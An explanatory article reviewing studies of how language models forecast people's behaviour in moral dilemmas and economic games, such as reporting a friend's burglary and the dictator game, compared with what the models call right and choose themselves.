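# What language models predict people will do in moral situations, and what they choose themselves

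## Three questions to ask a model about a moral situation, and how the answers are scored

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Because the models learn from an enormous body of human writing, they can plausibly describe how people behave, and some researchers in psychology and economics now use them as stand-ins for human participants. Other people ask them for advice. For both uses, it matters how accurately a model predicts what people do when they could cheat, share money, help a stranger or report a crime. Researchers have also put models in the same situations and found that what a model chooses often differs from what it predicts people will do.

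### One burglary, asked about in three ways

Suppose someone sees their best friend pry open the doors of a house to steal the valuables. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gave six language models this case and many like it. Each description ended with one of three questions: a rightness question (is it right to report it?), a forecast question (do people report it?) or a choice question (do you report it?).

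OpenAI's o3-mini answered yes to the rightness question about the best friend, citing justice, other people's safety and the protection of property. It answered no to the forecast question, giving as its reason that loyalty and the pain of betraying a friend would hold many people back. Across all the cases and all six models, more than 90% of the answers to each of the rightness and choice questions were yes, compared with around half for the forecast question.

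A person could give o3-mini's two answers without contradicting themselves, since reporting a friend may be both right and rare. In psychology, a descriptive norm is what most people do in a situation, and a prescriptive (or "injunctive") norm is what people approve of or think should be done. Robert Cialdini and colleagues made the distinction well known in 1990 with research on littering. Nearly everyone in a park may disapprove of litter even while the ground is covered with it. A forecast question is about the descriptive norm, and a rightness question is about the prescriptive one.

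The choice question is harder to interpret. A person's intention to act depends on what seems right, what others expect and what seems feasible. A model isn't actually in the situation, so its answer doesn't describe anything it will do. The word "you" is also ambiguous, because in English it can mean people in general ("do you tip in Japan?") as well as the person addressed. The answers still matter, because a model that gives advice or acts for a user has to choose something, and it may choose what it calls right or what it predicts people would do.

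Only the forecast question can be checked against what people actually do, and nobody has measured how many people would report a best friend in the burglary scenarios. The yes-or-no format also hides the size of a model's estimate. A model should answer no to "do people report it?" whether it estimates that 45% of witnesses report or only 5%. The figure of around half is the share of prompts that drew a yes, so it should not be read as a prediction that half of all witnesses report. To test forecasts properly, researchers need situations in which many people have already made a real choice, so they mostly use economic games.

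### Five games and how people play them

An economic game is a small experiment in which participants make decisions that affect each other's earnings, usually for real money, so anyone who wants to look generous has to pay for it. *Economic Games* (Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules and usual results of all five games below, along with what a purely selfish player, who cares only about their own earnings, would do. It also explains that game theory does not itself require selfishness. A player who likes giving money away and acts on that preference consistently is rational in the technical sense. The selfish prediction depends on the added assumption that people want only more money for themselves.

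In the dictator game, one participant receives a sum, say 10 dollars, and decides how much to pass to another, who has no say. A selfish dictator passes nothing. Christoph Engel's meta-analysis (a pooling of earlier results) of 616 dictator experiments found that dictators gave about 28% on average. Few give exactly that share, though. Thielmann and colleagues report that roughly a third keep everything, a third give some but less than half, and a third give half or more. Dictators give substantially less when they have had to earn the money first.

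In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A selfish responder would accept any offer above zero, so a selfish proposer who foresees this would offer the smallest amount possible. But Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offer 40% of the sum on average and responders refuse 16% of offers. Responders almost always refuse less than 10% and hardly ever refuse 40% or more, so a proposer may offer 40% only out of prudence.

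In the trust game, a trustor can send some of their money to a trustee. The experimenter triples whatever the trustor sends, and the trustee then returns any amount they like. A selfish trustee returns nothing, and a trustor who expects that sends nothing. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) covers 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. Trustors typically send half of what they have, and trustees return about 37% of the tripled amount. At those rates, a trustor who starts with 10 dollars sends 5, which becomes 15, and gets back about 5.55, an average gain of about 55 cents.

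The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Each member decides how much of their money to put into a common pot, and the experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all members, whether or not they contributed. If four people have 10 dollars each and the pot doubles, every dollar contributed returns 50 cents to each member, so the contributor loses 50 cents and the other three gain. If all four contribute everything, each ends with 20 dollars. A member who keeps their 10 while the rest contribute everything ends with 25, so a selfish player contributes nothing. People usually contribute much more than nothing but much less than everything they have. They contribute more when each dollar returns more to the contributor, and when members can talk to each other.

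In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's move. In the version that Thielmann and colleagues print, each gets 5 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator 1. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does (7 against 5, or 3 against 1), so two selfish players both defect and get 3 each when they could have had 5. David Sally's 1995 meta-analysis of 37 studies found average cooperation of 47%, but individual studies ranged from 5% to 97%. The payoffs explain a good part of that spread. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, reviewed 96 studies and separated the risk of cooperating alone from the temptation to exploit a cooperator. Risk best explained the differences in cooperation between games played once, and temptation those between games played for a fixed number of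 rounds. A forecast of cooperation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the payoffs.

The dictator game is the only one of the five in which the player choosing does not need to predict what anyone else will do. In the other four, a player's best or kindest move can depend on what they expect their partner to do. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024), in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, chose the dictator game for this reason. Other researchers use tasks that tempt people to lie, such as reporting a private die roll for pay.

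### Getting a forecast out of a model

The most direct method is to ask for the whole distribution. Capraro and colleagues pasted the instructions of real dictator experiments into a chatbot and asked it to imagine 1,000 people in the country where the experiment took place and estimate, with a margin of error, how many would make each choice. In one experiment, the dictator took what they wanted from an envelope holding ten 1-dollar bills. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, estimated that 200 people would keep everything, 300 would leave something less than half, 350 would split equally, 100 would leave more than half and 50 would leave it all. The researchers then divided each group evenly over the amounts it covered, so the 300 became 75 people leaving each amount from 1 to 4 dollars. Average giving in this forecast is 3.75 dollars, or 37.5%.

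This method produces a full forecast from a single reply, and the question is clearly about other people. But the even division is the researchers' guess about what GPT-4's rough categories stand for. The reply also began by citing tendencies from behavioural economics and game theory, so some of the forecast may be recall of published results on a very well-known game. Recall is a good way to get an answer right, but it doesn't guarantee much about forecasts for situations that nobody has studied.

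Another way to get a forecast is to simulate participants one at a time. The researcher tells the model that it is taking part in the experiment, sometimes adds a persona prompt (an instruction to answer as a described person, such as a 60-year-old nurse or someone selfish), records one decision, and repeats this hundreds of times. The tally of decisions is the forecast. Simulation is closer to how the human data were collected, and it allows comparisons between groups of people. However, each prompt looks like a choice question, so if a model leans towards splitting the money equally when it answers for itself, that lean may carry over to each simulated nurse. A model that gives the same answer nearly every time will also understate how much people differ, for example by forecasting that almost everybody accepts an offer that only 60% of people accept.

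The third way is to read the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, without having it write one. Before a model produces the next fragment of text, called a token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, described a game and its history up to a real participant's decision, ended the prompt where the decision would appear, and recorded the probability of each possible decision. They then rescaled these probabilities to add up to one. If a model gives "accept" a probability of 0.54 and "reject" 0.36, with the remaining 0.10 spread over irrelevant words, the forecast chance of acceptance is 0.54 divided by 0.90, or 60%. The rescaled figure becomes unreliable when too much of the probability goes to irrelevant words, so the researchers discarded comparisons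 in which a model put less than 80% on the decision words.

Reading probabilities gives the same result on every run and works even for models that do not follow instructions. But it requires interpreting a 60% probability for the next word as 60% of people making that choice. The prompts also described the participant's role and had the model fill in the move, which is closer to a choice question than a forecast question. Shapira and colleagues also tested other wordings, including one that asked directly what a human would do.

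### Rank accuracy and level error

With forecasts and real results side by side, there are two different things to check. Rank accuracy is how well the forecasts order situations from low to high. Level error is how far the forecasts lie above or below the real rates on average. The usual measure of rank accuracy is the Pearson correlation, written r. With $f_i$ for the forecast in situation $i$, $h_i$ for the human result, and bars for averages over all situations,

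$$r = \frac{\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)(h_i - \bar h)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)^2 \, \sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^2}}, \qquad \text{level error} = \bar f - \bar h.$$

An r of 1 means that forecasts and results fall on a perfect straight line and rise together, 0 means they have no linear relation, and −1 means they fall on a perfect straight line but one falls as the other rises. Suppose dictators in four versions of an experiment give 10, 20, 30 and 40% of their money, and compare three invented forecasts.

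| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | r | Level error (points) | Average miss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real giving | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | | | |
| High forecast | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 1 | +20 | 20 |
| Flat forecast | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | undefined | 0 | 10 |
| Timid forecast | 24% | 25% | 26% | 27% | 1 | +0.5 | 9 |

The high forecast places the versions correctly relative to each other, so its r is 1, but it predicts that people will be far more generous than they are. It can be used to tell which version of a fundraising letter will bring in more money, but not to budget for the proceeds. The flat forecast is right on average but useless for choosing between letters. Its r is undefined because forecasts that never vary make both the top and the bottom of the fraction zero. It still has a smaller average miss than the high forecast, where the miss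 is the size of the error for each version, regardless of direction.

The timid forecast shows that a bad prediction can score well on both r and level error. It ranks the versions correctly and gets the average nearly right, but it predicts a 3-point difference between the extreme versions when the real difference is 30 points. Correlation doesn't measure how large the effects are, so a careful study reports effect size separately.

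Capraro and colleagues compared GPT-4's forecasts with what people gave in 94 versions of the standard dictator game. People gave 30.6% on average and GPT-4's forecasts averaged 42.4%, a level error of about +12 points.

Some researchers use the Spearman correlation, which applies the same formula to ranks instead of percentages. A forecast of 10, 11, 12 and 90% for the four versions would have a Spearman correlation of 1 and a Pearson correlation of about 0.79. The choice of benchmark matters more when comparing studies. In games of several rounds, every participant has a different history, so Shapira and colleagues correlated forecasts with single decisions, each coded as 1 or 0. For simpler games and lotteries, where many people faced the same problem, they used the share of people who chose each option. Values of r from these two procedures are not comparable. If half of all participants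 accept with a probability of 30% and the other half with 70%, a forecaster who knows each person's probability gets an r of only 0.4 against single decisions, because the probabilities don't determine what each person decides. Against the shares in the two groups, the same forecaster gets an r of 1.

None of these scores applies directly to a choice question, because a model's own choice doesn't have to match any fact about people. Researchers can instead measure how far the choice is from the model's forecast, from its answer about what is right, and from what people did. Suppose a model gives away half its money and forecasts that people give 40%, when people give 28% on average. The model is more generous than people are and than it predicts them to be. Its forecast is 12 points too high. Giving half is not an error, though it would make the model a poor stand-in for a human participant.

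### From base model to post-trained model

Developers build today's assistants in stages, which may help explain why a model's own choices differ from its predictions of what people will do. They first train a model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The resulting base model may answer a question or continue with more questions, because many web pages list questions together. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually start by training it further on examples of good answers, then train it on people's preferences. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative answers to the same request, a separate model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, uses the comparisons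 without the separate scoring model. Many papers call a post-trained model "aligned" or "instruction-tuned".

Shapira and colleagues hypothesize that pretraining and human feedback teach a model different things. Text records what people do, including bluffing, holding grudges and free-riding, and a base model has to capture all of this to predict the text well. Raters reward answers that are cooperative, fair and socially appropriate, so a model trained on their ratings may learn to predict what people approve of instead of what they do. Capraro and colleagues had earlier suggested that GPT-4's overly generous forecasts might come from human feedback, though they said the training text could also be the source.

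The second possibility is worth taking seriously because writing is not a neutral record of how people behave. It includes many sermons, advice columns and stories about heroes, and a base model learns from those too. Post-training might also improve forecasts, if only by making the model answer the question it was asked.

The hypothesis also has a weaker and a stronger form. In the weaker form, post-training changes what a model chooses but not what it knows about people, so its forecasts stay realistic. The answers about the burglary fit this form, since the forecasts are far below the model's own choices, but they cannot show how realistic the forecasts are. In the stronger form, post-training also shifts the forecasts towards what people approve of. Testing either form requires the same model before and after post-training, and real human decisions to compare it with. Shapira and colleagues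 assembled 120 such before-and-after pairs, and which version forecast better depended on the kind of decision.

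## Reporting a friend's crime: what is right, what people do, what the model does

The burglary by a best friend is one of 1,296 prompts in *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*. The study adapts the whistleblower's dilemma, in which someone who learns of wrongdoing has to decide whether to report the person responsible to a third party, such as the police or an employer. Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) argued in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* that fairness, which requires treating every wrongdoer alike, conflicts here with loyalty, which requires treating one's own people better. The dilemma is useful for comparing what is right, what people do and what the model does, because many people who know they ought to report a friend would keep quiet.

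### The prompts

Each prompt fills in a short template in which someone witnesses a crime committed by, for example, a stranger, a colleague or their parent. The prompt ends with one of the three questions, and the model must answer yes or no and give a reason. The researchers used three kinds of crime at four levels of severity. GPT-4 drafted the scenarios, and the researchers checked them by hand.

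| Severity | Assault | Fraud | Burglary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Shoving someone in a hallway | Adding $20 to a travel claim | Taking small goods through an open back door |
| Moderate | One blow that leaves a bruise | Adding $200 over several receipts | Lifting a latch to take boxed goods |
| Major | Repeated punches that leave visible injuries | Adding $2,000 with altered invoices | Smashing a glass door and emptying the shelves |
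| Critical | A beating that breaks bones | Adding $20,000 with invented vendor slips | Cutting through a security gate and clearing the stockrooms |

The wrongdoer is a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a family member, and each relationship is worded in three ways (the friend can be a "close", "best" or "longtime" friend). Four severities and four degrees of closeness make 16 combinations. Each question has 27 prompts per combination (three crimes, times three descriptions of the crime, times three wordings of the relationship), or 432 in total. The reporting rate for a combination is the share of its 27 prompts that the model answered with yes.

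The six models were Claude 3.5 Haiku (Anthropic), Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google), GPT-5 mini and o3-mini (both OpenAI), Qwen3 30B A3B Thinking (Alibaba) and DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek). They date from 2024 and 2025, so the results describe an earlier generation of models. According to the main text, the researchers ran every prompt three times with different random seeds and averaged the answers, but according to an appendix, they ran each prompt once. If the appendix is right, small differences between combinations could be due to chance, but a gap as large as the one between 90% and 50% very likely isn't.

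### How severity and closeness changed the answers

In all six models and for all three questions, the reporting rate rose with the severity of the crime and fell as the wrongdoer's relationship to the witness became closer. The size of these effects depended heavily on the question. When the models were asked what is right, each one's median reporting rate over the 16 combinations was above 0.9, so closeness could make little difference. Their forecasts of what people would do were much lower and varied widely across combinations. The models' own choices resembled their answers about what is right.

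o3-mini's two reasons in the burglary case both mention the obligation to report and the tie to the friend, and they differ over which of the two wins. In its rightness answer, personal relationships shouldn't outweigh the responsibility to act on a crime.

### Counting moral words

To identify the values in the models' reasons, the researchers used the Moral Foundations Dictionary, a list of words that psychologists have sorted into five kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A program finds every listed word in a model's reason and divides the count for each concern by the total. Sanctity words rarely appeared, so the researchers used only the other four concerns.

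In the burglary case, o3-mini's reason for its answer about what is right contains five listed words. "Theft", "rights" and "justice" belong to fairness, "harm" to care and "protect" to authority, so fairness has a share of 0.6, care and authority 0.2 each, and loyalty 0. Its reason for the forecast contains three listed words. "Loyalty" and "betraying" belong to loyalty and "illegal" to authority, so loyalty has a share of 0.67.

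In all six models, the share of loyalty words was higher when the model predicted what people would do than when it judged what was right or said what it would do itself. Reasons for reporting the friend tended to contain more fairness and authority words, and reasons against reporting more loyalty words. In a regression, each step closer in the relationship generally raised the share of loyalty words, and each step up in the severity of the crime lowered it. Closeness had the larger effect, and the shifts were strongest in predictions of what people would do.

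Counting words this way can misrepresent a model's reasoning. "Family", "kin", "company" and "group" are all loyalty words in the dictionary, so a model that mentions "a family member" scores for loyalty even if it goes on to say that family ties are irrelevant. Such words are especially likely in answers to prompts about parents and siblings. "Fraud" and "theft" count towards fairness and "punching" towards care, though a model may only be restating the crime. o3-mini's answer about what is right scores zero for loyalty, although it explicitly ranks other considerations above the friendship. Reasons contain only 5.77 listed words on average, 0.90 of them about loyalty, so a single word can change the shares considerably.

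Vocabulary therefore probably explains some of the rise in loyalty words with closeness. It can't easily explain all of the rise, because all three questions used the same scenarios and the rise was steepest for forecasts.

Waytz and colleagues had trouble using an earlier version of the dictionary to analyse people's written accounts of real decisions. Few participants used any of the listed words, and a handful of outliers seemed to drive the result, so they paid human coders to read the accounts instead. The 2026 researchers repeated their own analysis with Mformer, a classifier that estimates how likely a text is to express each moral concern, and found the same patterns. This addresses the worry that longer answers simply contain more moral words, but Mformer may still give high loyalty scores to answers that mention loyalty only to dismiss it.

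### Are the forecasts accurate?

The researchers compared the models with people on 80 of the scenarios. Four annotators judged whether the witness should report each case and picked the values at stake. (The paper describes the annotators as hired in one passage and as members of the research team in another.) The Spearman correlation between the models' judgments and the annotators' averaged 0.94 over the six models.

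The researchers present this as a check on the forecasts, but the annotators were asked what is right. If people think it is more right to report a beating than a shove, and a model forecasts that more witnesses will report the beating, the correlation will be high whatever real witnesses do. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot directly assess how well the forecasts match real behaviour.

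Even as a comparison with opinions, the result is weaker than 0.94 suggests. The average miss was 0.254 in the appendix (0.227 in the main text), about a quarter of the scale. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest Spearman correlation of the six models, 0.976, but also the largest average miss, 0.389. All four annotators gave the same answer in only 61% of cases. The researchers describe the dilemma as having relatively clear expectations, and the models mostly answered the rightness question as if it did, but people found it less clear-cut.

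Waytz and colleagues asked 83 people how likely they would be to report each of seven offences, from stealing a dollar from a restaurant's tip jar to fatally stabbing a shop owner, if the offender were a stranger, an acquaintance, a close friend or a close family member. Two other groups answered the same questions after writing short essays, one group on why fairness matters more than loyalty and the other on why loyalty matters more than fairness. The table gives average willingness to report on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely).

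| Group | Stranger | Acquaintance | Friend | Family member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group (83 people) | 5.32 | 5.02 | 4.48 | 4.27 |
| Second group (142 people) | 5.42 | 5.16 | 4.31 | 4.00 |
| Third group (151 people) | 5.23 | 4.89 | 4.09 | 3.74 |

People were less willing to report someone closer to them, as the models predicted. Their willingness was 1.0 to 1.5 points lower for a family member than for a stranger, though the first group's rating for family members was still slightly above the midpoint of the scale. The essays made a difference mainly for close relationships. In the second group, people who had argued for fairness rated their willingness to report a family member at 4.44, compared with 3.56 for people who had argued for loyalty. For strangers, the two ratings were almost the same.

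Waytz and colleagues asked another 135 people to recall a real occasion when someone they knew had done something wrong. They asked some for a case they had reported and the others for one they had not. Coders found fairness among the reasons in 44 of the 61 accounts of reporting, but in only 4 of the 74 accounts of staying silent. They found loyalty in 14 of the accounts of reporting and 36 of the accounts of silence. Loyalty, o3-mini's explanation for why people protect a friend, is therefore a common reason for staying silent, but it was absent from about half of those accounts.

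In people, too, the effect of closeness depends on how severe the crime is. Warren (2019), in *When people close to us behave immorally, we are inclined to protect them*, described ten studies by Aaron Weidman and colleagues with almost 3,000 participants. In the first, participants named nine people, from distant acquaintances to partners, imagined each of them committing a crime, such as an illegal download or a burglary, and said whether they would tell the truth if a police officer asked. They were more inclined to lie for those close to them, and the difference was largest for the most serious crimes. Baldwin, Berg and colleagues (2024), in *Culture Shapes Moral Reasoning About Close Others*, counted more than 25 such experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. For severe crimes, they found that closeness had an effect of 0.9 standard deviations, which is large by the standards of psychology.

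The 2026 researchers compared their models with people only on the two simpler trends, that reporting rises with severity and falls with closeness. Their regression on moral words has separate terms for closeness and severity but none for their combination, so it cannot show whether closeness makes a bigger difference as crimes get worse. The reporting rates for the 16 combinations could be used to check this, which would be a harder test of whether the models can predict how people treat their friends.

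In almost all of this human evidence, people predict their own conduct. Weidman and colleagues suspected that their participants had underestimated how readily they would lie for someone they love. Waytz and colleagues measured something closer to conduct. They showed online workers a careless piece of work, supposedly done by the previous worker, and asked whether to block that person from future studies. Workers who had just written about fairness were more willing to block the person than those who had written about loyalty, but none of them knew the offender.

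*The role of personality in whistleblowing* (Fischer and colleagues, 2024) cites a large survey of actual reporting by Australian public servants, in which 39% of those who had witnessed wrongdoing in their organisation disclosed it. That figure is weak evidence of how often people would report a best friend for burglary. Even at work, it is unclear whether closeness to a colleague makes people more or less likely to report them, according to *Psychological and Hierarchical Closeness as Opposing Factors in Whistleblowing* (Batolas, Perkovic and Mitkidis, 2022). An earlier review suggested, against intuition, that employees are more likely to report a colleague they are close to, but later studies gave mixed results.

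### What a yes or no leaves out

People who learn that a friend has committed a crime can do more than report it or keep quiet. Across five experiments with 2,170 participants, *The Relational Nature of Punishment* (2026) found that people want less punishment by the authorities for someone close to them, but punish that person more themselves and are more likely to confront them directly. Baldwin and colleagues asked participants in the United States and Japan to describe in their own words what they would do. Americans more often said they would ask the offender why they had done it, or help them, for example by warning them about the police. Japanese participants more often said they would try to persuade the offender to put things right, for instance by turning themselves in. A yes-or-no question about reporting cannot properly record a model's prediction that a witness would persuade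 their brother to confess.

The forecast question also doesn't specify which people it is about. The 2026 researchers suggest that a model that gives little weight to loyalty may be culturally selective, because some collectivist societies, including parts of East and South Asia, emphasize relationships and roles more. But when Baldwin and colleagues compared the United States and Japan, Americans said they were more likely to protect a close offender from the police, averaging 4.51 on a six-point scale, compared with 3.56 for Japanese participants. Japanese participants were also more likely to regard reporting as the loyal thing to do, which is another reason not to treat every mention of loyalty as an argument for silence. The study covered only two countries, so it doesn't show that the 2026 researchers are wrong about other collectivist societies.

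### Whose friend is it?

Models don't witness burglaries, and the choice question, "Do you report it in that situation?", also doesn't make clear whether the model is the burglar's friend. The template calls the burglar "their best friend", meaning the friend of an unnamed witness. The version that o3-mini received says that someone is breaking into a house and that the one responsible is "their best friend", without mentioning a witness. Judging by its reasons, o3-mini understood what the researchers meant. But a model that took the question literally would be a bystander with no friend to be loyal to, so its choice would match its rightness answer even if it gave loyalty a lot of weight. The words "in that situation" may be enough to put the model in the witness's place, but we can't tell from the study which reading a model adopted.

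Waytz and colleagues, by contrast, told participants to imagine that they had witnessed the crime themselves and that the offender was their friend. The difference may matter, since Weidman and colleagues found that people were less protective when they thought about themselves in the third person. Rerunning the choice question with "your best friend" would be cheap, since the whole set of answers cost the researchers about $200.

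DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a usable answer to only 81.7% of the choice questions, compared with more than 99% of the other two kinds. The researchers attribute unusable answers mainly to technical failures and not to refusals, but technical failures should affect all three kinds about equally, so some of the missing answers may have been objections to the premise. Whatever the cause, DeepSeek's reporting rate covers only the choice questions to which it gave a usable answer, and it cannot have said yes to more than about 82% of the full set.

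If the models really do choose what they judge to be right, they differ from people. Participants in the studies that Warren described generally rated a crime as just as immoral when someone close to them committed it, yet said they would protect that person. *What we would (but shouldn't) do for those we love* (2021) is about the same split. The models predict that people will protect their friends, but mostly choose to report the friend when asked what they would do themselves.

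The researchers worry that advice from such a model can seem detached from how people reason and act. That concern is fair when a user's sister has padded a travel claim by $20, but much less persuasive when she has put someone in hospital. A model that recommended silence because most people would stay silent would be a poor adviser. The researchers caution against using their findings to push models towards a single answer.

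### The OLMo comparison

The researchers also looked for signs that post-training creates the gap between what models call right and what they expect of people. They used OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, in two sizes, 7 and 32 billion parameters. For each size, they compared a variant tuned to follow instructions with one tuned to reason before answering.

The four variants gave very different results. One answered yes to 99% of both the rightness and the choice questions and to 78% of the forecast questions. Two others answered yes to 77% and 84% of the rightness questions, 61% and 53% of the choice questions, and only 13% and 11% of the forecast questions. The fourth reversed the usual order, answering yes more often to the forecast questions (75%) than to the rightness questions (58%) or the choice questions (60%). In all four, the model's choices were closer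 to its answers about what is right than to its forecasts, which gives some support to the main finding.

The researchers conclude that post-training may contribute to the bias towards what ought to be done. Their comparison can't show this, because all four variants had already been through post-training. They left out the base models because, they said, the test needs a model that reliably follows instructions. Shapira and colleagues avoided this problem in their games by reading the probability a model gives to each possible decision, and the same method would work for a yes or a no. The comparison is between two styles of post-training, in models that also differ in size and version (OLMo 3 for the smaller pair, OLMo 3.1 for the larger). There are also no human answers to show which of the very different forecasts was most accurate.

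### Other dilemmas

No other group appears to have repeated the whistleblower study. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) uses related cases where loyalty conflicts with honesty but there is no obvious crime. In one, a person discovers that a close friend at work has made a serious mistake that would probably lead to disciplinary action, and the friend asks them to say nothing. In another, someone decides not to tell a friend something about the friend's romantic partner that the friend would almost certainly want to know.

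Cases like these would test the main finding better. A model can answer a burglary case by following the law, so one that always chooses to report will look as though its choices follow its moral judgment. No law settles whether to tell a friend about their partner, and thoughtful people disagree about it. If a model's choices there still matched its answers about what is right, case by case, it would be much harder to explain the match by a rule about reporting crime.

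## Forecasts of how much money people give away

Economists have run the dictator game hundreds of times with real money, so researchers can check forecasts about it, unlike forecasts about the burglary. Capraro and colleagues gave three chatbots the instructions from 108 dictator-game experiments and compared the chatbots' forecasts with what the participants had done. The chatbots were the 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat, which the companies have long since replaced.

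### The experiments and the prompt

The researchers searched the literature for game instructions and asked colleagues for them on two professional forums. They also accepted unpublished studies, because journals may favour certain results. The 108 sets of instructions came from 38 articles and 12 countries, and covered three types of game. In 94 standard games, the dictator could give away any amount from zero to the whole sum. In 8 games with a "take" option, the dictator started with more money than the recipient and could give some of it away or take some of the recipient's. In 6 "extreme" games, the dictator had to give everything or nothing.

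After each set of instructions, the researchers repeated the envelope game's forecast question about 1,000 people. They deleted each chat before starting the next so that one forecast couldn't influence another. They then sorted each answer into steps of 10% of the sum.

For 11 of the 108 experiments, GPT-4's categories didn't fit these 10% steps. In a Finnish experiment with 16 euros, it estimated that 400 of 1,000 people would give between 1 and 4 euros, or up to 25%. The researchers asked GPT-4 to redo the forecast in 10% steps, but after several attempts its numbers still didn't add up to 1,000. They converted the forecast themselves, putting 160 people at 10%, 160 at 20% and the remaining 80 in the next step. Leaving out the 11 experiments made little difference to the results.

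The answer format may have raised the forecasts somewhat. In both replies that the draft prints in full, GPT-4 listed categories from giving nothing to giving everything and put some people in each, including 100 who give well over half and 50 who give it all. Few people give more than half in real dictator games, so putting some people in every category raises the average.

There is also a small puzzle in the data. The printed reply about the envelope of ten 1-dollar bills works out at average giving of 37.5%, but the appendix records 43.2% for that experiment, so the researchers may have scored a different reply. (People actually gave 44.9%.)

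Bard and Bing did much worse. Bard mistook the dictator game for the ultimatum game, and its corrected forecast for 1,000 people added up to 11,200 people. Each time the researchers pointed out a mistake, Bard apologised and gave another wrong total. When they tried a simpler version with 10 cents, Bard listed "keep all" and "donate 0" as separate choices.

### GPT-4 expected too many people to give everything

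GPT-4's forecast of average giving was too high in 74 of the 94 standard games, and overall it was 12 points higher than what people actually gave. For 41 of these games, the researchers also had the full distribution of what people gave. The last row of the table covers the rest.

| Share of dictators who... | Real | GPT-4's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| Give exactly half | 25.9% | 15.7% |
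| Give everything | 8.5% | 21.6% |
| Give some other amount | 30.9% | 40.4% |

GPT-4 correctly predicted that the amounts people give peak at nothing, half and everything. A forecast based only on the average would have had a single peak around 30%. But GPT-4 expected more people to give everything than to give half, when in fact three times as many people gave half as gave everything.

GPT-4's forecasts don't fit the weaker form of Shapira and colleagues' hypothesis, that a post-trained model's picture of people stays realistic. GPT-4 expected about 22 people in 100 to keep everything, but about 35 did, so it underestimated selfishness in a game that measures little else. Models don't always err on the side of kindness, and in some other tasks they expect people to be more rational than they are. But asking a model to forecast what other people will do doesn't guarantee a realistic answer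 about selfishness.

GPT-4 overestimated giving across different subsets of the experiments. For the 69 standard games that were online before 2021, when its training data ended, it forecast giving of 39.9%, while people actually gave 29.2%. For the 60 from English-speaking countries, the figures were 42.9% and 30.7%. A regression found no significant link between the size of the overestimate and the length of the instructions, the number of citations or whether the participants were students. If GPT-4 had been reproducing published results, its forecasts should have been most accurate for the most cited papers.

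### Could GPT-4 tell generous experiments from stingy ones?

The draft doesn't report a correlation between forecasts and real giving, but its appendix lists the average forecast and the average amount given for almost every game. The correlation calculated from those averages is about −0.03 across the standard games, so GPT-4's forecasts did not help rank those games by how much people gave.

Some of GPT-4's forecasts were far off. In one American experiment people gave 59.6% and it forecast 17.5%, while in a Spanish one people gave 12.0% and the forecast was 52.5%. Chance probably explains part of the error, because a single chatbot reply is a noisy measurement and the draft mentions repeated forecasts only for the six extreme games. Averaging many replies per experiment might have revealed a weak relationship between the forecasts and what people gave.

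GPT-4's forecasts were far too high for seven versions of an experiment by Kuang and Bicchieri. People in these versions gave between 23% and 31%, but GPT-4 forecast between 56% and 80%. The appendix labels the versions "social norm" followed by a word such as "should", "appropriate" or "approved", so the instructions probably included some message about what others approve of. GPT-4 may have treated a prescriptive norm (people approve of giving) as a descriptive one (people give), but this is only a guess, since the labels don't show the exact wording. Excluding these seven versions doesn't remove the general bias. The forecasts are still about 10 points too high, and r is still close to zero.

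### Taking, stealing and boosting

When dictators may also take money, fewer of them give anything and fewer split equally. GPT-4 predicted both changes. It expected 77.4% to give something in the standard games and 55.5% in the games with a "take" option, and it expected equal splits to fall from 23.6% to 8.5%. (The 15.7% in the table covers only the 41 games with a known distribution.)

GPT-4 got the average badly wrong, though. It forecast that dictators would on balance give 17.6%, but they took 16.7%. Its forecasts of whether giving would rise or fall were also unreliable within a single study. In John List's 2007 experiment, people gave 26.6% in the standard game, gave 6.6% when they could take 1 dollar, and took 49.6% when they could take up to 5 dollars. GPT-4 forecast that they would give 41.5%, 15.5% and 32.0%. It correctly predicted that people would be less generous when they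 could take 1 dollar, but wrongly predicted that they would become more generous again when they could take up to 5.

The six extreme games came from an earlier study by Capraro and Vanzo. The games had the same choices and payoffs and differed only in the verb describing the action. The table shows how many people made the altruistic choice, which for "steal" means not stealing.

| Verb | Real | GPT-4's forecast |
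|---|---|---|
| Boost | 5.0% | 36.9% |
| Give | 8.5% | 32.5% |
| Donate | 11.5% | 33.8% |
| Demand | 14.5% | 37.5% |
| Take | 15.5% | 40.0% |
| Steal | 29.5% | 55.0% |

For these games, the researchers asked for each forecast eight times and averaged the answers. GPT-4 correctly predicted that "steal" produces the most altruism, presumably because people don't like to think of themselves as thieves, but it did not predict that "boost" produces the least. The correlation over the six verbs is about 0.91, but nearly all of it comes from "steal", because with only six data points, one correct forecast for a word with a strong effect is enough to produce a high correlation. The forecasts are also 25 points too high on average.

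### Where the optimism might come from

Capraro and colleagues couldn't tell whether GPT-4's optimism came from the training text or from human feedback, because OpenAI had released only the finished model. The feedback may have taught it to be "politically correct" about people.

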